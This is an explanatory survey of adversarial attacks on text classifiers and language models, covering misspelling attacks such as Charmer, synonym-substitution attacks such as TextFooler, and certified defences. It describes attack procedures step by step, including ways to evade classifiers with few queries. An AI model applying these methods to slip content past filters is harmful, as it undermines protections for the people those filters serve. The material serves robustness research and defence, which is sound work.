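The search over single edits is exhaustive, so 45.8% is BERT's exact robust accuracy for this set of edits. Checking every pair of edits would take too many model runs. A review with ten words like "beautiful" has about 2,500 versions with one edit and 2.8 million with edits to two different words. The greedy search keeps the most damaging first edit and varies only the second, so it takes fewer than 5,000 runs.

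This search can miss errors. Suppose the most damaging single edit to a review is to the third word, but the only pair of edits that changes the label is to the fifth and eighth words. The search keeps the edit to the third word, so it never tries that pair, and the review counts as correct. The 24.6% is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy for two edits.

To check validity, Pruthi and colleagues had people judge 50 reviews that the attack had altered successfully and 50 unaltered ones. The judges found the sentiment preserved in 48 of the altered reviews and 49 of the unaltered ones. With only 50 altered reviews, the true share of invalid examples could still be above 10%, but even that would explain only a small part of the drop in BERT's accuracy.

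### Restoring words before classification

Training BERT on misspelt reviews barely helped. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 47.0% after one edit and 20.2% after two, and the second figure is lower than with no defence. Training on randomly misspelt reviews did worse, at 41.0% and 15.8%. The models fitted their training examples well but did not generalise to misspellings of words they had not seen attacked.

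Pruthi and colleagues therefore put a second model, a word recogniser, in front of the classifier. It predicts each original word from the possibly misspelt text, and the classifier receives only those predictions. Developers can train the recogniser once, without labelled examples, and reuse it with different classifiers.

The recogniser is a semi-character recurrent network, a design by Sakaguchi and colleagues. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order. It then reads the sentence in both directions, using the surrounding words to help identify each word. Swapping internal letters doesn't change a word's representation, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" are identical to the recogniser. Training on reviews with artificial misspellings teaches it to handle the other three edits.

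Its vocabulary covers only 10,000 words, and 5.25% of the words in the test reviews had never appeared in its training reviews. Pruthi and colleagues compared three fallbacks for words that it does not recognise:

- Pass-through leaves the word as it is, misspelt or not.
- The neutral fallback replaces it with "a", a word about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- The background fallback consults a second recogniser, which has a vocabulary of about 78,000 words from a larger collection of film reviews.

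The next table compares them with After the Deadline, the best freely available spelling corrector the researchers found. The word error rate is the share of words that the corrector gets wrong when almost every longer word is misspelled. Sensitivity is explained below. All figures are percentages.

| Protection for BERT | Word error rate | Sensitivity | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
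| None | | | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| After the Deadline | 11.2 | | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Pass-through | 10.2 | 30.3 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Background fallback | 6.9 | 14.7 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Neutral fallback | 10.6 | 11.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The neutral fallback gave the best results under attack, although it restored fewer words correctly than either of the others. The background fallback had the lowest word error rate, 6.9%, but with BERT it trailed the neutral fallback by two points after one edit and half a point after two. With the word-only model, it scored 59.6% after one edit and 49.0% after two, compared with 63.2% and 54.0% for the neutral fallback. Plain pass-through also beat the background fallback with that model, so better spelling correction does not guarantee more robustness.

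### Sensitivity

An average error rate leaves out how much choice the recogniser gives the attacker. Pruthi and colleagues measure this with sensitivity, the number of different inputs that the attacker can get through to the classifier, as a share of the misspellings tried:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)), \ldots, V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

Here *s'₁* to *s'ₙ* are the misspelt versions of a text *s*, *W* is the recogniser, and *V* converts its output into the form that the classifier reads. The symbol #ᵤ counts the distinct results, and 𝔼 averages over texts. In the experiment, the versions of each text came from applying each possible edit to one randomly chosen word.

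Suppose the recogniser restores 200 of the 251 misspellings of "beautiful" but not the other 51. With the neutral fallback, the classifier receives either "beautiful" or "a", so the sensitivity is two distinct inputs out of 251, or 0.8%. With pass-through, a word-piece model receives "beautiful" and 51 different strings, so the sensitivity is 21%. A word-only model would replace all 51 strings with the same placeholder, so its sensitivity would be 0.8% again. The measured sensitivities follow the same pattern. For word-only models, pass-through and the neutral fallback both had a sensitivity of 11.3%, while for the other models the sensitivity with pass-through was 30.3%.

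The background fallback guesses a specific word where the neutral fallback makes no guess. It is therefore right more often, but its wrong guesses are also more varied, which gives an attacker more options.

A recogniser that turned every word into "a" would have the lowest possible sensitivity but be useless. Sensitivity also cannot rank one type of edit against another, because it divides the number of different results by the number of edited versions. A recogniser that restores all six swaps of "beautiful" scores 17%, while one that produces two different results from 201 insertions scores 1%, even though only the second gives the attacker a choice of results.

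### Paraphrase detection

The best fallback depends on the task. Pruthi and colleagues also tested BERT on 200 pairs of sentences, asking it to decide whether the sentences in each pair had the same meaning.

| Protection for BERT | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 60.0 | 31.0 |
| After the Deadline | 89.9 | 75.8 | 61.6 |
| Pass-through | 89.0 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Neutral fallback | 84.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

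The neutral fallback loses almost nothing under attack, but it starts five points lower because it replaces correctly spelt names that the recogniser does not know. Names matter more for comparing two news sentences than for judging whether a film review is favourable. Pass-through is better for comparing news sentences except after two edits, when the neutral fallback leads by one point, or two sentence pairs.

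### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence may appear to work only because the attack was not designed for it, so the important test is an adaptive attack. Pruthi and colleagues partly meet this standard. They treat the recogniser and classifier as a single system and search for edits that change its final label. When only one edit is allowed, they try every edit in the perturbation set, so an attacker who knew every detail of the defence could do no better within that set.

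The perturbation set, though, strongly favours the defence. The recogniser relies heavily on a word's first and last letters, which the attacker may not change. It ignores the order of the internal letters and was trained on the same four edits that the attacker uses. A real attacker, such as a spammer disguising a word, would have no reason to keep to these limits.

In *Robust Encodings* (2020), Jones, Jia and colleagues still kept each word's first and last letters fixed but allowed one edit in every word, including short ones. "The movie was miserable" could become "thae mvie wis misreable", one of about 432 million permitted versions. They attacked BERT protected by the neutral-fallback recogniser, using a beam search that sampled only a few misspellings of each word. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 89.6% to 53.2%, and the average across six tasks fell from 78.2% to 35.3%. Because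 the search covered a tiny fraction of the permitted versions, Jones and colleagues expected the worst-case accuracy to be much lower.

The recogniser was still far better than no defence, since unprotected BERT averaged 6.6% accuracy under the same attack. But it lowered accuracy on unaltered text more than the results on film reviews had suggested. Average accuracy fell from 86.2% to 78.2%, and on one small task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 71.1% to 54.9%. Jones and colleagues then built a defence with so few distinct outputs that they could check every one.

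Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) questioned the limits in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. Their attack, Charmer, first inserts a space at each possible position in the text to find the 20 positions where this disturbs the model most. It then tries every character at those positions, as well as deletions, and keeps the most damaging change. It repeats this until the label changes or it reaches the maximum number of edits, which is ten for short texts. The next table shows Charmer's success rate on film reviews as the limits are lifted one at a time, against BERT with a recogniser of the type Pruthi and colleagues designed.

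| Limits on the attacker | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| All five limits in force | 70.3 |
| May edit the same word more than once | 74.1 |
| May edit words of fewer than four letters | 74.6 |
| May edit the last letter of a word | 93.9 |
| May edit the first letter of a word | 98.6 |
| May use characters other than lowercase letters | 99.2 |
| No limits | 100.0 |

Even with all the limits in force, Charmer's 70.3% success rate leaves accuracy under attack at only about 26%, compared with the 68.0% that Pruthi and colleagues reported for two edits. Charmer can make more edits than their attack and can replace a letter with any other, not just its keyboard neighbours. But its successful attacks needed only 2.1 edits on average, so the number of edits probably explains only part of the gap.

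Letting an attacker change the first letter, the last letter or other characters almost eliminates the remaining protection. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that word recognition gives a false sense of robustness. For the tests without limits, this conclusion depends on whether the altered reviews are still valid. They argue that an attacker can change the meaning of one word as long as the sentence keeps its meaning, and they measure similarity by comparing sentence vectors. But changing "not" to "now", which the original limits forbid, can reverse a review with a single edit. The 100% may therefore include examples where the model was right to change its answer. The 70.3% figure is less affected by this problem.

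They consider adversarial training more promising, which contradicts the earlier results. Training BERT against Charmer lowered the success rate of one-edit attacks from 64.0% to 20.3%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.4% to 87.2%. Pruthi and colleagues had fine-tuned an already trained model on randomly selected successful misspellings, so the results may differ because of how the training was done and how strong its adversary was. The training against Charmer helped only with character edits, and an attack that replaced whole words succeeded about 95% of the time before and after it.

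### Searched edits against large language models

Charmer also works on large language models that act as classifiers. The attacker puts the text into a prompt and reads the probability of each label as the model's next token. Against Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, a faster version of the attack succeeded on 95.5% of film reviews with an average of 2.6 edits. An older method that picks important words and then misspells them at random succeeded on 50.8%, with twice as many edits. Much of the attack's success thus comes from searching for the right letter as well as the right word. Both figures were measured without the reading-study limits, so the earlier doubt about validity remains.

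Attackers can search for effective misspellings on one model, then use them against another that reveals only its answers. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on reasoning questions that repeatedly samples misspellings of the important words and keeps the one most likely to cause a wrong answer. The researchers ran it on freely downloadable models to build a fixed set of misspelt questions, which also noticeably reduced the performance of larger, closed models.

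Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, further reduced the computation needed for the search and applied it to Polish. They trained a small classifier on each task and found the most important words using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. They then misspelt those words at random and tested three larger models on the altered text. The table shows the percentage of keyboard-error attacks that succeeded, averaged over different numbers of altered words. Bielik is a model built for Polish.

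| Task | Bielik | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting abusive contract clauses | 28.5 | 7.6 | 33.3 |
| Rating shop reviews from 1 to 5 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 34.6 |
| Spotting cyberbullying | 45.2 | 34.8 | 14.8 |
| Sentiment of medical and hotel reviews | 30.2 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Sentiment of product and university reviews | 43.2 | 7.5 | 13.7 |

No model was robust on every task, not even Bielik, which specialises in Polish. The search chose letters at random and without using the models under attack, so an attack aimed directly at them would probably succeed more often. But some of the failures may have little to do with the search. On contract clauses, every type of edit, including the removal of Polish accents, changed between 22% and 34% of Llama's correct answers, which suggests that its answers on this task were already unstable. Removing accents can also change a word's meaning,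 as when "kąt" (angle) becomes "kat" (executioner).

Tests with random misspellings instead measure how much performance a model loses on average. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, found that many large models still performed well when nearly every word had its letters shuffled. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off lost about nine percentage points to keyboard errors. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) even uses the four edits from the 2019 attack as random noise, applying them once to a fixed set of texts, and explicitly distinguishes this from an adaptive attack.

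New defences against misspellings have become rarer, which Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, attribute to the cost of experimenting with large models. They also doubt that spelling correction could ever solve the problem, because a word often has no single correct spelling. "Labor" and "labour" are both correct, and correcting a dialect spelling may remove information that the task needs.

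*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of the search from the effect of the damage itself. It adapts the gradient method of Ebrahimi and colleagues to replace whole tokens in a large language model's input. The gradient gives a shortlist of 50 replacements for each position. Because the gradient is only a rough estimate of each replacement's effect, the program then runs the model on these candidates and accepts a replacement only if it makes the text harder for the model to predict. For every accepted replacement, a control text receives a random token in the same position, so any difference between the two texts is due to the choice of token. However, a replacement can be any token in the vocabulary, so the altered text may not keep its meaning.

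## Synonym substitution and the check on preserved meaning

A spelling corrector cannot detect an attack that swaps one correctly spelt word for another. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review that advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" flipped BERT's label from negative to positive. Like misspellings, synonyms test a model for oversensitivity. The test is fair only if people would still give the altered text its original label, and most attacks use another program to judge whether they would.

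### How a substitution attack works

Roth and colleagues divide an attack into goal, transformations, constraints and search method, following *TextAttack* (2020), the paper on the software library of that name. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) points out that the transformation and the constraints together determine the search space, which is the perturbation set.

TextFooler, the attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), works in four steps:

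1. It ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's score for the correct label falls.
2. For the most important word, it collects candidates from counter-fitted word vectors. These are word vectors that researchers have adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart.
3. It filters the candidates. A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered text must stay close to the original according to a sentence encoder, a model that turns a passage into a single vector.
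4. It tries the remaining candidates. If one changes the label, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

TextFooler needs the model's scores but not its gradients. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) note in *Elephant in the Room* that a real system may reveal only the label.

The filters measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some attacks use the squared distance between the vectors instead, but for vectors *u* and *v* of length 1 the two measures are interchangeable:

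$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

TextFooler accepts replacement words whose cosine similarity to the original is as low as 0.5. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues has a much stricter word filter, which allows a squared distance of at most 0.5, equivalent to a cosine similarity of at least 0.75.

The genetic attack starts by making a population of altered texts. In each, it replaces one word, chosen at random rather than by ranking, with the candidate that most helps the attack. To make the next generation, it picks pairs of texts, favouring those that come closest to fooling the classifier. It builds a child from each pair by taking each word from one parent or the other, then makes one more substitution in the child. A language model removes candidates that fit badly with the neighbouring words. Jia and colleagues later proved classifiers robust over a perturbation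 set adapted from this attack.

*BERT-ATTACK* (2020) uses BERT to generate candidate substitutes. It leaves the original word in place and takes BERT's predictions for that position, which tend to be closer in meaning than predictions for a hidden word. If the last word of "I like the cat" were hidden, as in BERT's training, "dog" would fit as well as "cat". Leaving the words in place also means that the attack needs to run BERT only once per text. BERT's predictions do not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack removes antonyms with a dictionary, but it makes no other check on meaning.

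The table compares the three attacks, with the settings of the genetic attack taken from its version in TextAttack.

| | Genetic attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of words | Random | Most important first | Most important first |
| Candidates | Up to 8 neighbours among counter-fitted vectors | Neighbours among counter-fitted vectors | BERT's predictions for the position |
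| Filters | Word distance, language model | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence encoder | Antonym dictionary for sentiment tasks |
| Search | Population of 60, up to 20 generations | Greedy | Greedy |
| Limit on changed words | 20% | None | 40% |

### How people rated the altered texts

Morris and colleagues sort the rules that an altered text may have to follow into four kinds of constraint, which they illustrate with Shakespeare's line comparing someone to a summer's day:

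- *Semantics*: the meaning must stay the same, so "winter's day" breaks the rule.
- *Grammaticality*: the change must not introduce errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- *Overlap*: the text must keep most of its characters, which rules out heavy misspelling.
- *Non-suspicion*: a reader must not suspect tampering, as one might with "Am I gonna compare thee".

Which of these matter depends on the attacker. Someone uploading a pirated document can make obvious changes to get it past a filter, because the people downloading it won't mind them.

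Morris and colleagues checked whether the genetic attack and TextFooler satisfy the constraints on meaning, grammar and suspicion, as they are designed to. They showed crowdworkers successful attacks beside the original texts and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They required an average of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked how similar the two texts were. Morris and colleagues consider that question too lenient, because people call two long sentences similar when they differ by one word, even if that word reverses the meaning.

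The genetic attack scored lower even though its word filter is stricter. Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler's sentence encoder made the difference.

They also ran a grammar checker, LanguageTool, on each original text and its altered version. It found more errors in the altered version for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, the checker found "a" or "an" before a plural 294 times in the altered texts and 20 times in the originals. For example, a "grating, emaciated flick" became "a grates, lanky flick".

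In a separate test on short film reviews, judges decided whether each text was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They marked 57% of TextFooler's texts and 19% of the originals as altered.

### Filters set to match human judgement

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters. They used human ratings of word pairs to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between a word and its replacement. For whole texts, they generated examples at five similarity thresholds and chose 0.98, where people on average agreed that the meaning was the same. They also used a different sentence encoder and rejected any change that introduced an error according to LanguageTool.

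The next table gives attack success rates against BERT in percent and average ratings for meaning out of 5. In SNLI and MNLI, the model must say whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first.

| Data | TextFooler success | TFAdjusted success | TFAdjusted without the word threshold | TextFooler rating | TFAdjusted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
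| Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | | |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | | |

The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset, and the ratings rose to about 4. The threshold for single words caused most of the drop. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDb reviews, even though the sentence encoder's similarity threshold was still 0.98. IMDb reviews are so long that changing one word barely changes the encoder's vector. The original TextFooler reduces this problem by comparing only the 15 words around each substitution.

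The tighter filters also left fewer altered examples for training. From 9,595 training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 altered examples and TFAdjusted only 825. Adding either set to the training data did not significantly change robustness. Alzantot and colleagues had also found no benefit, but the original TextFooler paper had reported one. Results varied a lot between training runs, so Morris and colleagues suspect that the earlier improvement came from a single lucky run.

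### Looser constraints and better search

TextFooler's developers had reported that their attack succeeded more often than the genetic attack. The two attacks differ in both search method and filters, so the comparison could not show which was responsible for the difference. Morris and colleagues therefore ran both search methods with the same filters on 1,000 short film reviews.

| Filters | Greedy search, success (%) | Genetic search, success (%) | Greedy search, queries per text | Genetic search, queries per text |
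|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1 | 95.0 | 77 | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6 | 12.0 | 27 | 4,432 |

The genetic search did slightly better than TextFooler's greedy search with either set of filters, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from allowing replacements that the genetic attack would have rejected. With TextFooler's filters, the greedy search needed only about a fortieth as many queries as the genetic search.

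Changing the filters shifted the greedy search's success rate by 80 percentage points, while changing the search method shifted it by at most four. In the earlier experiment by Alzantot and colleagues, changing the search method made a 45-point difference. They used a different greedy search, which may partly explain the discrepancy. TextFooler's loose filters may also admit so many damaging replacements that even a simple search finds one. Attacks with different filters choose from different sets of perturbations, so the one with the higher success rate is not necessarily the better adversary.

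### Preserved meaning and preserved labels

An altered text can lose some of its meaning and still be a valid test of a sentiment classifier. In one of TextFooler's examples, a film's "clever bits" became "clever smithereens", which is a poor paraphrase but leaves the reviewer's opinion of the film unchanged. In another, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", and a changed label was reasonable. Both changes lower the rating for preserved meaning, but only the second makes the test invalid. A substitution can also preserve meaning and still make a test invalid. Morris and colleagues mention the task of telling modern English from Shakespeare's, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label.

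Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether people give altered texts the expected label. They used nine word-substitution attacks on classifiers for film and business reviews and recruited 378 people to read the altered reviews mixed with unaltered ones. Readers gave the expected label to 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the unaltered ones.

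According to the paper's summary, people would put the remaining 28.14% of altered texts in a different class. But readers also disagreed with the expected label on 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of this disagreement. Results also differ greatly between attacks, which the average doesn't show.

| Attack | Expected label (%) | Judged computer-altered (%) | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
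|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 | 2.58 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8 | 21.4 | |

Readers could barely tell the original labels of reviews altered by BAE and CLARE, since guessing between two labels would give 50%. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack take their candidates from a masked language model, which predicts words that fit a position, and "terrible" fits almost anywhere that "wonderful" does. TextFooler and FGA, a faster version of the genetic attack, use counter-fitted vectors. Readers' results on the reviews they altered did not differ significantly from those on unaltered reviews.

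The ratings from Morris and colleagues show that TextFooler often damages the meaning of a review, but in the study described above it seldom changed the label that people gave the review. If that study is representative, many of the successful attacks that the stricter filters removed were valid for testing sentiment classification.

Dyrmishi and colleagues' sample may not be representative, though. All the texts had at most 50 words, and they were chosen to cover the range from few to many changed words evenly. An ordinary attack would not produce such an even spread, although the study found no correlation between the number of changed words and validity. Xu and colleagues obtained a worse result for TextFooler on short restaurant reviews. When the attacks were strong enough to bring the classifier's accuracy down to about 74%, 69% of people's answers matched the original sentiment, compared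 with 86% for unaltered reviews. Of the remaining answers on the attacked reviews, 21% of the total gave the opposite sentiment and 10% were "cannot tell".

They conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment. Restaurant reviews tend to use blunt words such as "awesome" and "awful", which may leave an attack few ways to change the model's label without changing the opinion. The two studies' results may also differ partly because one let readers answer "cannot tell", while Dyrmishi and colleagues made theirs choose between positive and negative.

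Most of the attacks look unnatural even when they are valid. Readers judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be the work of a computer, compared with 21.43% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that such texts pose little threat to a system whose output people check. That argument does not apply to a fully automatic filter, because nobody reads the text before the classifier decides.

### Errors in the similarity model

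Because the filter is a model, an attack can succeed by exploiting the filter's mistakes instead of the classifier's. Morris (2020) gives an example in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, using a classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. In the first sentence, two bearded men are sitting side by side, and in the second, two men are sitting down. The classifier correctly predicts that the second follows from the first. An attack changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly changes its prediction to "contradiction". But the filter, a sentence encoder, rates the two versions of the second sentence as similar, so the test counts the classifier's correct answer as an error. Morris calls such cases second-order adversarial examples.

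Altered texts whose meaning has changed make up a larger share of an attack's apparent successes than the error rate of the meaning filter would suggest. Suppose a filter approves 100 altered versions of a favourable review, but five have become unfavourable. A good classifier correctly changes its label on those five and makes a real mistake on one of the other 95. The filter was wrong about only 5% of the versions it approved, but five of the six apparent successes are invalid. A greedy search also tends to favour those five, because it selects the words that lower the classifier's score most. The invalid share grows as the classifier improves, because real mistakes become rarer while the filter's errors stay the same.

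Morris tested two similarity models by attacking them directly. His program replaced at least three words with their antonyms, using a language model to keep the text fluent, and looked for versions that the similarity model still scored above a set threshold. He compared this attack with an ordinary synonym attack on classifiers, using the same filter and a range of thresholds. The ordinary attack succeeded more than twice as often.

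Morris thinks this suggests that most examples from ordinary attacks may be real errors by the classifier. The evidence is indirect, because an attack that deliberately inserts antonyms does not show how often an ordinary attack inserts them by accident. The comparison is more useful for choosing between filters. Each filter received a score from 0 to 1, which was higher if it let through more synonym attacks for each antonym attack. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, scored higher than BERTScore in all nine comparisons. The smallest gap was 0.383 to 0.382, and the largest was 0.721 to 0.575. BERTScore is closer to human judgments of translation quality, so a filter that does well on ordinary text will not necessarily do well on attacks.

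Programs that judge grammar and fluency have similar faults. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people noticed new errors in 40.6% of altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. Xu and colleagues found that a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences classified word salad as acceptable. The AdvGLUE benchmark used people as well as programs to filter its attacked examples.

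### What strict filters discard

As Morris notes, strict filters also reject valid text if its similarity score is too low. The 0.9 threshold comes from average ratings, so it excludes pairs of good synonyms whose vectors lie further apart. It also does not account for the task, even though a change such as replacing "bits" with "smithereens" does no harm in a sentiment test.

TFAdjusted may have missed many valid examples. If only a quarter of the 7,382 examples TextFooler found in the training reviews were valid, that would still be more than twice as many as TFAdjusted found. TFAdjusted's success rates are therefore probably closer to a minimum rate of valid failures than to the true rate. They are not a strict minimum, because its examples' rating of about 4 is an average and some of them may also be invalid.

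Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the substitutions must preserve meaning and grammar. This fairly describes how the attacks performed, but it is weaker evidence of the models' robustness, because neither the greedy search nor the genetic search tried every permitted combination of words.

Some valid failures remain under the strict filters. Replacing "bits" with "traits" changed BERT's label for the review with the clever bits, although a classifier that has learned to recognise a reviewer's opinion should not depend on such a choice. BERT failed in this way on roughly one in ten of the short reviews it had originally labelled correctly. Even that low success rate could be useful to a spammer with many messages to send.

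### Newer classifiers

Recent papers still report success rates close to 100%, but often against old models. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) ran TextFooler and BERT-Attack on IMDb reviews and found success rates of 99.01% and 99.58%. Both attacks searched for damaging words by querying the classifier. The classifier was a standard 12-layer BERT, a 2018 design, fine-tuned on only 1,000 reviews.

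Their own attack does most of its searching in advance, by building a dictionary of substitutions that have fooled a classifier, such as "brainy" for "brilliant". It scores each substitution by how well it works and how little it changes the meaning. When attacking a new review, it applies the highest-scoring substitutions until the label changes. It succeeded 99.70% of the time with an average of 27 queries, compared with 107 for TextFooler. A dictionary built on a similar model worked almost as well, at 99.29%, so an attacker could build one without querying the target model.

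Five English teachers labelled 100 of this attack's altered texts and agreed with the original sentiment in 95.6% of cases. They rated the similarity to the original at only 3.6 out of 5 and described the texts as "clunky" and "unnatural". As in the TextFooler studies, the labels mostly stayed the same but the wording was visibly damaged. The teachers did not check the results of TextFooler or BERT-Attack, so the 99% figures for those attacks may include invalid examples.

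Enhos and colleagues also propose a defence that reverses known harmful substitutions. They tested it on texts that the attacks had already altered to fool the unprotected classifier. An adaptive attack would instead search for substitutions missing from the defence's dictionary.

In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, built on the scientific text encoder SPECTER2, that labels medical papers by type of study, such as a randomised trial or a case report. They replaced 30%, 50% or all of the medical terms in each paper's record with either synonyms or different concepts of the same kind. Changing "colorectal cancer" to a type of bladder cancer changes a paper's topic but not its study design, so the label should stay the same.

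Replacing terms with synonyms did less damage than replacing them with different concepts. In the harshest test, which replaced every identified term with a different concept and then randomly deleted, inserted or swapped words, the model lost 25.41% of the labels it had correctly assigned. Ming and colleagues call this an attack success rate, but it measures the effect of one altered version per paper, and no adversary queried the model to choose the replacements. Hiding the medical terms in half of the training papers and discouraging the model from relying on a paper's topic reduced the rate to 19.94%.

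Neither paper tests a current large language model against an attack that searches for synonyms that cause errors. The BERT results do not show how such a model would perform under this attack, nor do the SPECTER2 results show how that classifier would.

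## Proving robustness over every allowed substitution

A synonym attack may fail only because it never tried the damaging combination of words. Jia and colleagues let the adversary replace every word of a film review at once, with up to eight substitutes for each word. The median review then has 10³¹ allowed versions, and the review with the most has 10²⁷¹. Even 40 rounds of the genetic attack try only a tiny fraction of these versions, so its failure doesn't prove that the model is robust to the rest.

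Interval bound propagation calculates a range that must contain the model's score for every allowed version of the text, so no search is needed. If the whole range lies on the side of the correct label, the model is certified as robust on that text. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, and Jia et al. and Huang et al. adapted it to text in 2019.

### From a box of word vectors to a score

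The calculation finds the smallest and largest value of each coordinate across the vectors of a word and its substitutes. These values define a box that contains all the vectors. Suppose a review consists of one word with two substitutes, and the vectors have two coordinates. The classifier doubles the first coordinate, subtracts the second, and labels the review positive if the resulting score is above 0.

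| Point | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original word | (1, 0) | 2.0 |
| First substitute | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 |
| Second substitute | (0.6, −0.2) | 1.4 |
| Worst corner of the box | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 |

The box runs from 0.6 to 1 in the first coordinate and from −0.2 to 0.4 in the second. Its centre is *m* = (0.8, 0.1) and its half-widths are *h* = (0.2, 0.3). For weights *a* and a constant *b*, the score of any point in the box lies in the range

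$$a \cdot m + b \;\pm\; |a| \cdot h$$

which here is 1.5 ± 0.7, or 0.8 to 2.2. The true minimum is 1.2. The bound is lower because it belongs to a corner of the box where there is no word, but 0.8 is still above 0, so the proof succeeds. If the classifier required a score above 1, it would still label all three words correctly, but a bound of 0.8 could not prove it.

Ten such words have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. If the classifier adds up their scores, ten boxes give a lower bound of 8 without checking every combination, while the true minimum is 12. For a classifier this simple, one could also find the exact minimum by minimizing each word's score separately. That shortcut doesn't work for a neural network, because its later layers combine the words, but one can still compute the ranges one layer at a time.

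Each layer computes its ranges from those of the layer before. Weighted sums follow the rule above. Many networks then apply a function that never decreases, such as one that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The new range then comes from applying the function to the two ends of the old one. When two ranges are multiplied, the smallest and largest possible results are among the four products of their ends. Jia and colleagues worked out this product rule and a similar one for turning scores into probabilities, which they needed for recurrent networks and for attention, a mechanism that weighs words against one another.

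The ranges become looser, and each further layer can loosen them more, because the method treats numbers that depend on each other as if they could vary independently. For example, if *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives anything from −1 to 1.

### Training on the bound

For a network trained in the normal way, the final range is usually too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep it narrow. For each training example they minimised

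$$(1-\kappa)\,f + \kappa\,u$$

where *f* is the model's error on the original text, *u* is the upper bound on its error over all allowed versions, and *κ* sets the balance between them. They began with boxes shrunk almost to the original word vectors and let them grow to full size during training. Using full-size boxes from the start cost five points of certified accuracy. They also added a layer that learns to rearrange the word vectors so that a word and its substitutes fit into a tighter box. Without it, no convolutional network (one that combines neighbouring words) got above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data.

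The table gives percentages for a convolutional network on IMDB reviews and, on SNLI, a simpler model that adds up word vectors. The adversary could change only the second sentence of each SNLI pair.

| Training | IMDB, under attack | IMDB, certified | SNLI, under attack | SNLI, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9 | 0.1 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| With random substitutions | 35.2 | 0.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 |
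| On the interval bound | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

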